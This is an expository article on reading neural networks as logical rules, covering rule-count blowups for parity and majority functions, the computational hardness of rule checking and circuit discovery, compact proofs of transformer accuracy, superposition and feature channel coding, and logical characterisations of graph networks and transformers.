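Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs and is true when an odd number of them are true. Flipping any input changes the answer, so a conjunction that left one out would be wrong in some case it covers. Each conjunction must therefore mention all n inputs and covers only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations have an odd number of true inputs, so the DNF has 2ⁿ⁻¹ conjunctions. That is 524,288 for 20 inputs and more than 500 million for 30.

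A network needs only n hidden neurons in a single layer to detect whether an odd number of its n inputs are true. The first hidden neuron is active when at least one input is true, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output neuron has a threshold of 0.5, and its weights from the hidden neurons alternate 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. If five inputs are true, the first five hidden neurons are active and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is yes. If six are true, the sum is 0 and the output is no. With two inputs, this is the XOR network built from an OR neuron and an AND neuron.

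### Keeping the hidden neurons in the rules

Both explosions in rule count come from replacing the hidden neurons with their conditions. If the neurons stay in the rules as intermediate terms, the four-layer tree needs 40 rules of the form "at least two of these three", or 120 short conjunctions in plain DNF, and parity needs one rule per hidden neuron and one for the output.

The drawback is that each intermediate term needs a meaning. This is easy for parity, where the hidden neurons stand for "at least one", "at least two" and so on. In the tree, a reader has to keep track of 39 intermediate votes, which is tolerable if they correspond to something like districts and regions. Otherwise, the reader has 40 correct rules about unnamed things, as with the signals between the gates of a logic gate network. Replacing only the unnamed terms is a sensible compromise, but it brings back the multiplication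 wherever several unnamed layers follow one another.

### Checking a rule against a network

A short set of nested rules lets a reader work out the answer for any one input, but proving that a property holds for every input can still take enormous effort. Wurm proved that checking rules of the form "if the input satisfies one condition, the output satisfies another" is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks of step neurons.

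NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In co-NP, every "no" answer has such a proof. Checking a rule belongs to co-NP because a single counterexample shows that the rule fails. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

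To show that checking rules is this hard, Wurm starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any truth assignment makes a formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three literals. For a formula with q clauses, the construction is:

1. For each condition, the network has an input x between 0 and 1. One part of the network computes 2x − 1, which stands for the condition, and another computes 1 − 2x, which stands for its negation. Negative results become 0.
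2. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its three literals and reduces any total above 1 to 1.
3. The output neuron adds up the clause values and subtracts q − 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If an assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as 0s and 1s makes the output 1, which breaks the rule. Conversely, if any input makes the output 1, every clause contains a literal with a value above 0, and rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, so a fast way to check rules would also solve satisfiability quickly.

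For ReLU networks, Wurm's proof also suggests a way to check a rule. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly determine whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. But with 40 neurons, there can be more than a trillion patterns to check.

For a single neuron, computing one worst-case sum is enough to check whether a rule holds. Liu and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer, deciding whether the output is ever yes is already NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

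Wurm also found that, regardless of computing time, a finite list of rules relating input ranges to output ranges can completely determine a ReLU network's numerical output only if that output is constant. For example, if a network returns its input x, it obeys the rule "if x is between 0.3 and 0.4, the output is between 0.3 and 0.4". But any finite list of such rules leaves room for another network to differ slightly from the first and still obey them all. This limit doesn't affect networks with yes-or-no inputs, which always have a complete finite description.

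Formulas with degrees of truth avoid this limit because their values can vary continuously. Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, outlined an algorithm that uses such a formula to approximate an ordinary network as closely as desired. But some of its steps take doubly exponential time, the same kind of growth as the majority tree has with depth, and Holena considered the algorithm impractical without simplifications.

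### Finding the neurons that matter

A reader may need the rules of only a few neurons to explain one behaviour of a network. Researchers call such a group a circuit. One common definition of a circuit is a set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are switched off.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding small circuits is hard in many versions of the problem. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size reproduces the network's answer on a single input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input puts the problem in a class that is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means considering all inputs. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

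A proof in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows why circuits in a neural network are hard to find. It translates the problem of finding k people in a social network who all know one another into a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. This neural network contains a circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists, so finding a group of ten means finding a circuit of 57 neurons.

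The obvious method is to remove neurons one at a time as long as the behaviour remains. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network of six parts to show how this can go wrong. From two inputs, A and B, the parts compute B, A, A, "A XOR B", "A XOR B" and a constant 0. The network outputs the parity of these six values, which always equals B.

| Parts kept | What happens on removing more |
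|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Removing part 1 breaks the circuit, but some other parts are unnecessary |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| 2 and 4 | Any removal breaks it |
| 1 | This is the smallest circuit |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck in the second row, which has three parts when one would be enough. Even the third row is a dead end, because no sequence of removals leads from there to part 1.

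Adolfi and colleagues also point out that one can always quickly find a circuit that works and identify one neuron it can't do without. The method puts the neurons in some order and uses repeated halving to find a point where removing one more breaks the behaviour, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The other neurons in the circuit may still be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think existing search programs mostly find circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why those circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

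Explaining a single answer can also be computationally hard. For one neuron and one input, the shortest conjunction that guarantees the answer is easy to find by dropping the conditions that matter least, one at a time, until dropping the next could change the answer. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem becomes NP-hard with a single hidden layer, strengthening earlier results from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020).

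### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems are about the hardest networks of each size. If the standard conjectures are true, no method is fast on all networks, but one could still be fast on the networks that training produces. The network in Wurm's proof encodes an arbitrary logical puzzle, which people don't train networks to do. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but programs that solve it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a circuit on a single input can be translated into a satisfiability problem and given to these programs.

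They doubt that trained networks are generally easy, because the circuits found so far have so often been unfaithful or needlessly large. Hadad and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their program runs a network and a candidate circuit side by side, and removes a part from the circuit only if a verifier called α-β-CROWN can prove that the two outputs still stay close for every input in a small region around a chosen image. On standard test networks for images, the resulting circuits provably matched the network throughout such regions, whereas tiny changes to an image could break circuits that earlier methods had chosen by testing samples. But the guarantee covers only the region around each chosen image, so it falls well short of a rule for all images.

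### Small errors that cancel on average

A proof about a network can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how well a network is understood. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, a component that calculates how much each number should influence the output. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the network then copies the number with the most weight.

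Each proof consists of a program, which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this guarantee is valid. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
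| Bound whole groups of cases at once | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an adjustment for shared values | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because a transformer of this kind that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. The third replaces groups of cases with the worst case in each group. If it treats two parts of the calculation separately, it may use 5 for a number in one part and 60 for the same number in the other, which can't happen. The adjustment moves most of the shared number's effect into one part and recovers much of the lost accuracy. All four rows describe the same networks, which are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average, so the guarantees are lower only because the shorter proofs establish less.

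The main obstacle to shorter proofs was a large number of small terms with no apparent pattern. Suppose 10,000 terms are each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random and independent, their sum lies between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time, but in the worst case it is 100. Proving that the sum is small requires adding up the terms, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues met this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine the transformer's attention. The real error was small, but assuming the worst about how the individual errors combine gave a bound orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless.

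With more layers, such bounds can grow exponentially. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a proof for deeper networks that uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. At each layer, the bound on the error is

(largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error) × (bound from the previous layer) + (new error)

If every layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the error bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty, even if the real errors cancel. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives bounds that are informative for some single layers, but acknowledges that they are still too loose to guarantee anything about a complete model.

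In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross suggested retraining networks to suppress terms that do nothing. Terms that are noise in one calculation but essential in another are harder to deal with, because removing them would damage the network. He saw no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, although the 2024 paper speculates that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't accumulate. The paper also mentions another option, which is to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees.

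In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how far readable stand-ins for individual layers of GPT-2 could differ from the model when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. A verifier gave an upper bound on the largest difference, and a search for inputs that produce large differences gave a lower bound. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase reflects a real loss of faithfulness, not just loose upper bounds. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind lowered its upper bound by about 90 per cent. However, the verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to estimate separately which values could reach each layer.

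### Skills with no short list of rules

A network's rules may also be long because the task itself has no short rules. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long written instruction books for Go, but the books haven't captured expert play. Lillicrap and Kording expect the rules of good Go play to have a long tail, so a player who learns only a few of them still has much to gain from the rest.

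If so, a network that plays well must contain the information in that tail, and no exact translation into rules can be short. They make the same argument about recognising objects. Knowing what balloons are requires knowing that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from general principles. As evidence, they note that researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The code that trains such a network fits in fewer than 100 lines, so they recommend studying how networks learn.

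The argument is plausible but not a proof. Failure to find a short description doesn't show that none exists, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some trained networks can't be understood. They also treat a compact description as necessary for understanding, but a long one could still be understandable if readers need only one part at a time, as with an encyclopedia.

For the majority tree, such a local rule is short even though the full DNF has more than 14 million conjunctions. Any single yes follows from one conjunction, which mentions 16 of the 81 inputs, so that conjunction is enough to explain the answer.

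Approximate rules can also help. The simple rule "at least 5 of 9" agrees with the two-layer, nine-input tree on 89.5 per cent of all inputs, and "at least 14 of 27" agrees with the three-layer tree on 80.5 per cent. Lillicrap and Kording accept that an approximate model can be useful for limited predictions, such as how a person's eyes will move, but argue that compressed models tend to perform poorly in complex domains. The drop in agreement when the tree gains a third layer fits their view.

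For parity, justifying a single answer takes all n inputs, and a rule that ignores even one of them is right exactly half of the time. Whether short rules can explain a network therefore depends on whether it is more like parity or a majority vote. TREPAN's small decision trees agreed with their networks on roughly nine in ten new cases, so those networks were much closer to a majority vote. Nobody has shown that small trees can match a network that plays Go this closely.

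## Neurons that take part in several rules at once

Even when a short formula describes a network, reading the network one neuron at a time may not reveal it. Take the formula

(A AND B) OR (C AND D) OR (E AND F)

Three hidden neurons could each compute one AND. Alternatively, each of three ReLU neurons could have threshold 1 and weight 1 on four of the inputs, and the output neuron could add their outputs and have threshold 1.5.

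| True inputs | h₁ (A, B, C, D) | h₂ (A, B, E, F) | h₃ (C, D, E, F) | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| A, C and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes (wrong) |

The rule for h₁ is "at least two of {A, B, C, D}", which matches none of the three ANDs, and "A and B" is spread over h₁ and h₂. Chaining the neurons' rules describes the network exactly, but the DNF of that description has eleven conjunctions: the three ANDs and eight triples such as "A and C and E". The network is wrong on eight of the 64 possible inputs, the ones that satisfy a triple but none of the ANDs. If at most two inputs are ever true together, those eight never occur and the three ANDs describe the network exactly.

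### Distributed representations, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Thrun designed validity interval analysis for distributed representations, which spread one property over several neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network uses overlapping patterns to represent more features than it has neurons.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose feature P raises the activity of two neurons equally, while feature Q raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but their sum depends only on P and their difference only on Q, so each feature can be read separately. With a third feature, some of the patterns have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up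 a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) trace distributed representations to early neural network research, including a 1961 book by Frank Rosenblatt. They credit Arora and colleagues (2018) with the first discussion in modern deep learning of how networks could store many features in superposition. In 2020, Olah and colleagues developed this idea into the "superposition hypothesis" to explain polysemantic neurons, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that stored features this way. Most of this work was about storing features, but reading a network as logic also requires knowing how it computes new features from the stored ones.

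### An experiment with eight ANDs

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied this in networks that had learned a known formula. Their main example has 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output neuron. They paired the inputs at random and trained the network on an OR of the eight resulting ANDs:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR (x₀ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR (x₇ AND x₁₅) OR (x₈ AND x₁₀) OR (x₁ AND x₁₄)

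The training data were 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true conditions and an even chance of being a "yes". Training went through them 2,000 times.

The weights of the hidden layer can be written as a grid, with a column for each input and a row for each hidden neuron. After training, the grid looked random, apart from the row of one neuron that hardly contributed. The researchers then moved the columns of paired inputs next to each other and kept only the rows of neurons with a positive weight to the output, whose activity counts towards a "yes". In every remaining row, the two weights of each pair were almost identical.

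They call this arrangement feature channel coding. It works as follows:

1. Each AND has a code, which is a set of hidden neurons.
2. Both inputs of the AND have matching positive weights to every neuron in the code.
3. Each of these neurons has a threshold high enough that it takes both inputs to activate it properly. In the idealised version, the weights and the threshold are all 1, and the neuron outputs x + y − 1 when this is positive.
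4. The output neuron adds up the results. A true AND activates its whole code, whereas two inputs from different ANDs activate only the neurons that their codes share.

The paper lists the codes of three of the ANDs, from which we can work out some of the overlaps.

| True inputs | Correct answer | Neurons with positive weights on both |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | yes | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | yes | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |
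| x₉ and x₁₃ | yes | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₃ and x₅ | no | 6, 10, 15 |
| x₃ and x₉ | no | 0, 6 |
| x₃ and x₄ | no | 0, 4 |

"x₃ and x₁₁" is therefore spread over six neurons. Neuron 4 takes part in four ANDs: x₃ with x₁₁, x₀ with x₄, x₇ with x₁₅, and x₁ with x₁₄. It responds similarly to x₃ and x₁₁, which should give a "yes", and to x₃ and x₄, which should not. Only the whole set of active neurons distinguishes the two cases.

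The network didn't need to share neurons, since it had 16 and each of the eight ANDs needed only one. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that there are many more ways to compute the formula with overlapping codes than with separate neurons, so training is more likely to end up at one of them. They haven't proved this.

### Neurons that count against a "yes"

When x₃ and x₄ are true, neurons 0 and 4 still push the output towards "yes", but other hidden neurons, which have negative weights to the output, push it back. In these neurons, the two inputs of a pair usually have weights of opposite sign. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights on x₃ and x₄ but a negative one on x₁₁. If x₃ and x₁₁ are both true, their effects largely cancel and the neuron contributes little, but if x₃ and x₄ are true, their effects add up and the neuron lowers the output strongly.

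Such a neuron roughly detects an XOR, where one member of a pair is present without the other, but it misses some cases. With weights of 1 on x₃ and x₄, −1 on x₁₁ and x₀, and a threshold of 0, it would be active for x₃ and x₄ but not for x₃ and x₀. Other neurons with differently arranged signs are needed to cover the remaining combinations. The rule extracted from any one of these neurons would look puzzling, because the formula contains neither an XOR nor a negation.

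In another experiment, neurons of this kind did most of the computation. Adler and colleagues trained a network of the same size on an AND of eight ORs, beginning with "(x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂)". The hidden layer computed ANDs of negated inputs, such as "not x₃ and not x₁₁", rather than the ORs they had expected, and the output neuron returned false if any of these ANDs was true. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so the training examples could not have determined which one the network would use.

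### Recovering the formula from the weights

Paired inputs have similar weights, so one can find the pairs without running the network. The procedure ignores the signs of the hidden layer's weights, correlates each input's column of weights with every other column, and pairs each input with the one whose column correlates most strongly with its own. The following made-up weights, for the formula "(A and B) or (C and D)", show why it ignores the signs.

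| Neuron | A | B | C | D | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | positive |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | positive |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | negative |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | negative |

Columns A and B have a correlation of only −0.12 when the weights keep their signs, because neurons 3 and 4 give them opposite weights. Without the signs, the two columns are identical and their correlation is 1, while the correlation between A and C is −0.82.

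Adler and colleagues tested the procedure with various hidden-layer and training-set sizes, using ten random formulas for each combination. Given enough training examples, it almost always recovered the entire formula. It failed when there were too few examples, but in those cases the networks also made many errors on new inputs. These failures are hardly the procedure's fault, since a network that hasn't learned the formula may not contain it.

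The procedure has other limits, though. It finds only pairs, so the reader must already know that the formula consists of two-input ANDs. It assigns a partner to every input, including any that the formula doesn't use, and its answers can be inconsistent, with A matched to B but B matched to C. Without the signs, it probably can't distinguish an OR of ANDs from an AND of ORs, because the columns pair up in both.

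### When the codes no longer fit

Adler and colleagues tested how many ANDs a network can hold by training networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. The formulas had 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. They averaged the results over ten random formulas for each setting. In the "no" examples, three of the four inputs of some clause were true, so the networks had to recognise near misses.

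In networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, errors began to appear when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons. By then the codes had become very short. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, an average of 14 neurons per clause had positive weights on all four of the clause's inputs and a positive weight to the output. In all three network sizes, errors began when this average fell to between 1.5 and 2.

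Simple arithmetic predicts roughly where this happens. About half of the hidden neurons had positive weights to the output, and about half of those neurons' input weights were positive. With j hidden neurons and 32 inputs, that makes about 8j positive input weights. A clause uses four of them in each neuron of its code, so k clauses can have codes of about 2j/k neurons on average. This average is 2 when there are as many clauses as hidden neurons, but only because there are 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the same calculation would put the breaking point at twice as many clauses as hidden neurons, though these tests didn't vary the number of inputs.

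The estimate isn't a strict limit, because it counts each positive weight towards only one clause, while one weight can serve every clause that contains its input. With 64 clauses of four inputs each, each of the 32 inputs appears in eight clauses on average. For 32 hidden neurons and 64 clauses, the estimate gives one neuron per clause, which is also what weights with random signs would produce. Still, the trained networks' average codes were close to the estimate when errors began, and Adler and colleagues saw no sign of the networks switching to another method once the codes ran out.

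The neurons that count against a "yes" changed as well. With few clauses, they commonly had one positive and three negative weights on a clause. The paper's example has weights 2, −1, −1 and −1 and threshold −1:

- If all four inputs are true, the neuron outputs 0.
- If the first input and two of the others are true, it outputs 1, which counts against a "yes".
- If only the other three are true, it outputs 0 and misses the near miss.

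With more clauses, neurons with two positive and two negative weights became more common. In networks with 32 hidden neurons and four clauses, the codes for "yes" had formed by the second pass through the training data, but the errors disappeared only later, as the pattern of one positive and three negative weights spread. Extracting only these codes would have left out a necessary part of the computation. In an article for Red Hat, the researchers also report that when they fixed the number of clauses at 64 and increased the hidden layer from 4 to 128 neurons, errors fell as the codes became longer.

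A test on a task with 128 inputs measured how much the codes for "yes" explain by themselves. The network had to detect four consecutive 1s in a row of 0s and 1s. It missed 1.65 per cent of the positive cases and gave false alarms in 0.71 per cent of the negative ones. A program that used only the extracted codes and the activity of the neurons in them missed 7.66 per cent and gave false alarms in 6.82 per cent. In 83 per cent of cases, the program also identified exactly where all the runs of four started, although the network had learned only to report whether there was one.

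### Reaching beyond one hidden layer

In many networks, the inputs don't reach the hidden neurons directly. A language model, for example, first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Suppose an embedding converts A and B into A + B and A − B. A hidden neuron with weights 1 and 0 on these two numbers seems to use only one input, but its weights on A and B are both 1. Multiplying the grid of hidden-layer weights by the grid of embedding weights converts every neuron's weights this way at once.

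Adler and colleagues added two kinds of embedding to their 16-input networks, one of them random. The hidden weights looked random until the researchers multiplied them by the embedding matrix, which revealed the codes. Similarly, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), a study of networks that had learned modular arithmetic, reports that the structure that matters can lie in the relations between weight matrices, where an analysis of one matrix at a time would miss it.

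The multiplication is exact because only weights lie between the embedding and the hidden neurons' sums. Thresholds and ReLUs also lie between two hidden layers, so the same step doesn't work there. Adler and colleagues propose going through the network layer by layer, using the codes of one layer to work out which features the next one receives. They have no general algorithm for this, but suggest that a sparse autoencoder might supply the missing information.

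As a small step towards deeper networks, they trained networks with 32 hidden neurons to compute several formulas at once, each with eight four-input clauses and its own output neuron. With two formulas, the networks got both answers right in 97.3 per cent of test cases, and with three formulas, they got all three right in 95.05 per cent. Most of the neurons that counted towards a "yes" carried codes for one formula and had only small weights to the other outputs. With four formulas, which together have as many clauses as there are hidden neurons, error rates rose to about a third.

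### How many functions a layer can compute

The successful networks in these experiments shared neurons even though they didn't need to, since none computed more ANDs than it had hidden neurons. Researchers have also studied in theory how extensively neurons could be shared.

Hänni and colleagues considered how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. In their construction, each hidden neuron has weight 1 on a small random selection of inputs and threshold 1. The average output of the neurons that receive both A and B shows whether both inputs are true. If they are, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only A is true, a neuron is active only when it also receives another true input, which is rare if few inputs are true.

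For a fixed number of true inputs, the number of neurons needed for m inputs and a maximum error of ε grows only like

(log m)⁸ / ε²

whereas the number of pairs grows like m². The advantage appears only for very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log m)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. If we ignore constant factors and allow an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than the 500 billion it would take to give each pair its own.

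Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction by counting. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 inputs into pairs. If the same architecture has to be able to compute the formula for any of them, depending only on its weights, the weights must carry at least 21 bits of information to specify which one. The 16-neuron network, with 288 weights and thresholds, is nowhere near this limit. But if each AND has its own output and the network must be able to compute any list of m ANDs, the weights need on the order of m log m bits. A layer of n neurons that receives n signals has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, it can compute at most on the order of

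n² / log n

Adler and Shavit's limit for 1,000 neurons is roughly 100,000 ANDs, ignoring constant factors. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit without errors, provided that only a small, fixed number of inputs are true at once. A list with one rule per neuron would contain only about a hundredth of the rules in such a network.

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n. Storing features only requires patterns that don't overlap too much, while computing chosen ANDs also requires weights that specify which inputs belong together.

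The construction for all pairs computes about m²/2 ANDs with very few neurons, but it doesn't break the limit. As Shi and colleagues explain, the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. "All pairs" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a choice. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, so being able to read an AND from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it.

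*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise requirements for a related problem. A layer stores features as random patterns, some of the features are active, and a separate neuron for each pair reads its AND from the layer. For a million features with 100 active, the paper's formulas give a layer of about 20,600 to 29,500 neurons, although they are exact only in the limit of very large numbers. The higher figure applies if the average number of wrong ANDs must approach zero and each reading neuron has a threshold of 1.5, halfway between one and two active features. A smaller layer is enough if all the ANDs only have to be right together in almost every case, because rare cases with many errors can raise the average. Raising the threshold also reduces the number of neurons needed. The best threshold is closer to 2 because nearly 100 million pairs have exactly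 one active feature, while only 4,950 have two.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These proofs show what weights can do, but training may not find such weights. One early candidate for a trained network that does this had 50 hidden neurons and had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. However, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes this advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

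In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing from the start and changed how training measures error. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and did not learn the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When they moved one input's activity pattern onto the neurons of another input that used the same number of neurons, the largest output moved to the other input in every case. This is good evidence for codes that share neurons, although the functions are continuous rather than logical, and the network's outputs were systematically too small.

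In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of which were true at a time. In each neuron, every weight took either a positive or a negative value, apparently at random, so for any pair of inputs A and B there are four kinds of neuron, distinguished by the signs of their weights on A and B. The table shows their outputs for typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a threshold of −0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

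| A | B | 0.1 on both | 0.1 on A, −0.25 on B | −0.25 on A, 0.1 on B | −0.25 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single column is an AND, but adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is "A and B". The other inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons of each kind. Every neuron therefore contributes to every AND, unlike in the theoretical constructions, where each AND depends on only a few neurons. Newgas found the same arrangement in networks with enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. The additional neurons made the answers more accurate but also spread each AND over more of the network.

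## Symbolic readings of transformers and other large networks

Propositional rules refer to a fixed list of inputs, such as the letters at the 57 positions of a promoter sequence. But language models accept texts of different lengths, and graph neural networks accept graphs of different sizes, such as molecules. A single rule for all these inputs has to refer to positions or atoms in general. First-order logic does this with variables and quantifiers, as in "there is a position x that holds a question mark".

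Theorists have matched classes of transformers and other large networks with symbolic logics. They have proved that a matching formula exists, but interpreting a particular trained network requires other methods.

### Graph networks and counting neighbours

A graph consists of vertices, such as atoms, and edges that join them, such as chemical bonds. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for every vertex. In each layer, it adds up the lists of a vertex's neighbours, and ordinary neurons combine the total with the vertex's own list. If one of the numbers is 1 for red vertices and 0 for all others, a neuron with weight 1 on the neighbours' total and threshold 1.5 computes "at least two neighbours are red". This is an M-of-N rule in which N is the number of neighbours the vertex has. The next layer can use this to compute "at least three neighbours have at least two red neighbours".

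Graded modal logic is the logic of such nested counting statements. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) reports that Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that these networks can express exactly the same first-order properties as graded modal logic. The networks can also express properties that are not first-order. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 on the numbers of red and blue neighbours can compute "more red neighbours than blue ones", which no first-order formula can express for graphs of every size.

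Some graph networks also have a readout, which adds up the lists of numbers for all vertices in the graph. Barceló and colleagues showed that these networks can express everything in C², a version of first-order logic with only two variables and with counting quantifiers ("there are at least k"), but left open whether they can express other first-order properties.

Hauke and Wałęga proved that graph neural networks with global readout can recognise whether the arrows in a graph rank all its vertices, as in a tournament where every player beats everyone of lower rank. The usual definition of a ranking requires that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, which takes three variables to state. A network can avoid checking this condition directly by using a test from Funk and Kojelis (2026), *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, that needs only sums. A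 graph with n vertices is a ranking exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths. For example, three players who beat each other in a circle produce three arrows, as a ranking would, but three two-step paths instead of one.

Funk and Kojelis also identified two cases in which the match is exact again. In the first, every vertex has at most a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules. In the second, the network counts repeats of the same list among a vertex's neighbours only up to some limit. In both cases, the first-order properties the networks can express are those of graded modal logic extended with statements about "at least k vertices in the whole graph".

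### Transformers and rounding

A transformer turns each token in a text into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads update each token's list by adding a weighted average of information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones. Ordinary neurons then process each list separately.

A transformer can compute whether most tokens have some property by averaging over the text. First-order logic with majority, or FO(M), can express this too, because it adds the quantifier "for at least half of all positions". *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows how to translate transformers into FO(M) sentences if the number of bits in their calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This result is an upper bound on what such transformers can compute, and it doesn't show that every FO(M) sentence has an equivalent transformer.

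There are exact equivalences between transformers with fixed precision and temporal logics. The calculations of these transformers use the same number of bits for texts of any length, and in temporal logics a formula about one position can refer to earlier ones.

| Networks | Logic | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph networks without readout | Graded modal logic | Equivalent for first-order properties |
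| Graph networks with readout | C² | The networks can express all of C² and more |
| Transformers with logarithmic precision | FO(M) | Every transformer has a sentence |
| Transformers with fixed precision and slightly looser rounding | Temporal logic that counts positions | Equivalent |
| Transformers with fixed precision and rounding at every step | Temporal logic with "at some earlier position" | Equivalent |

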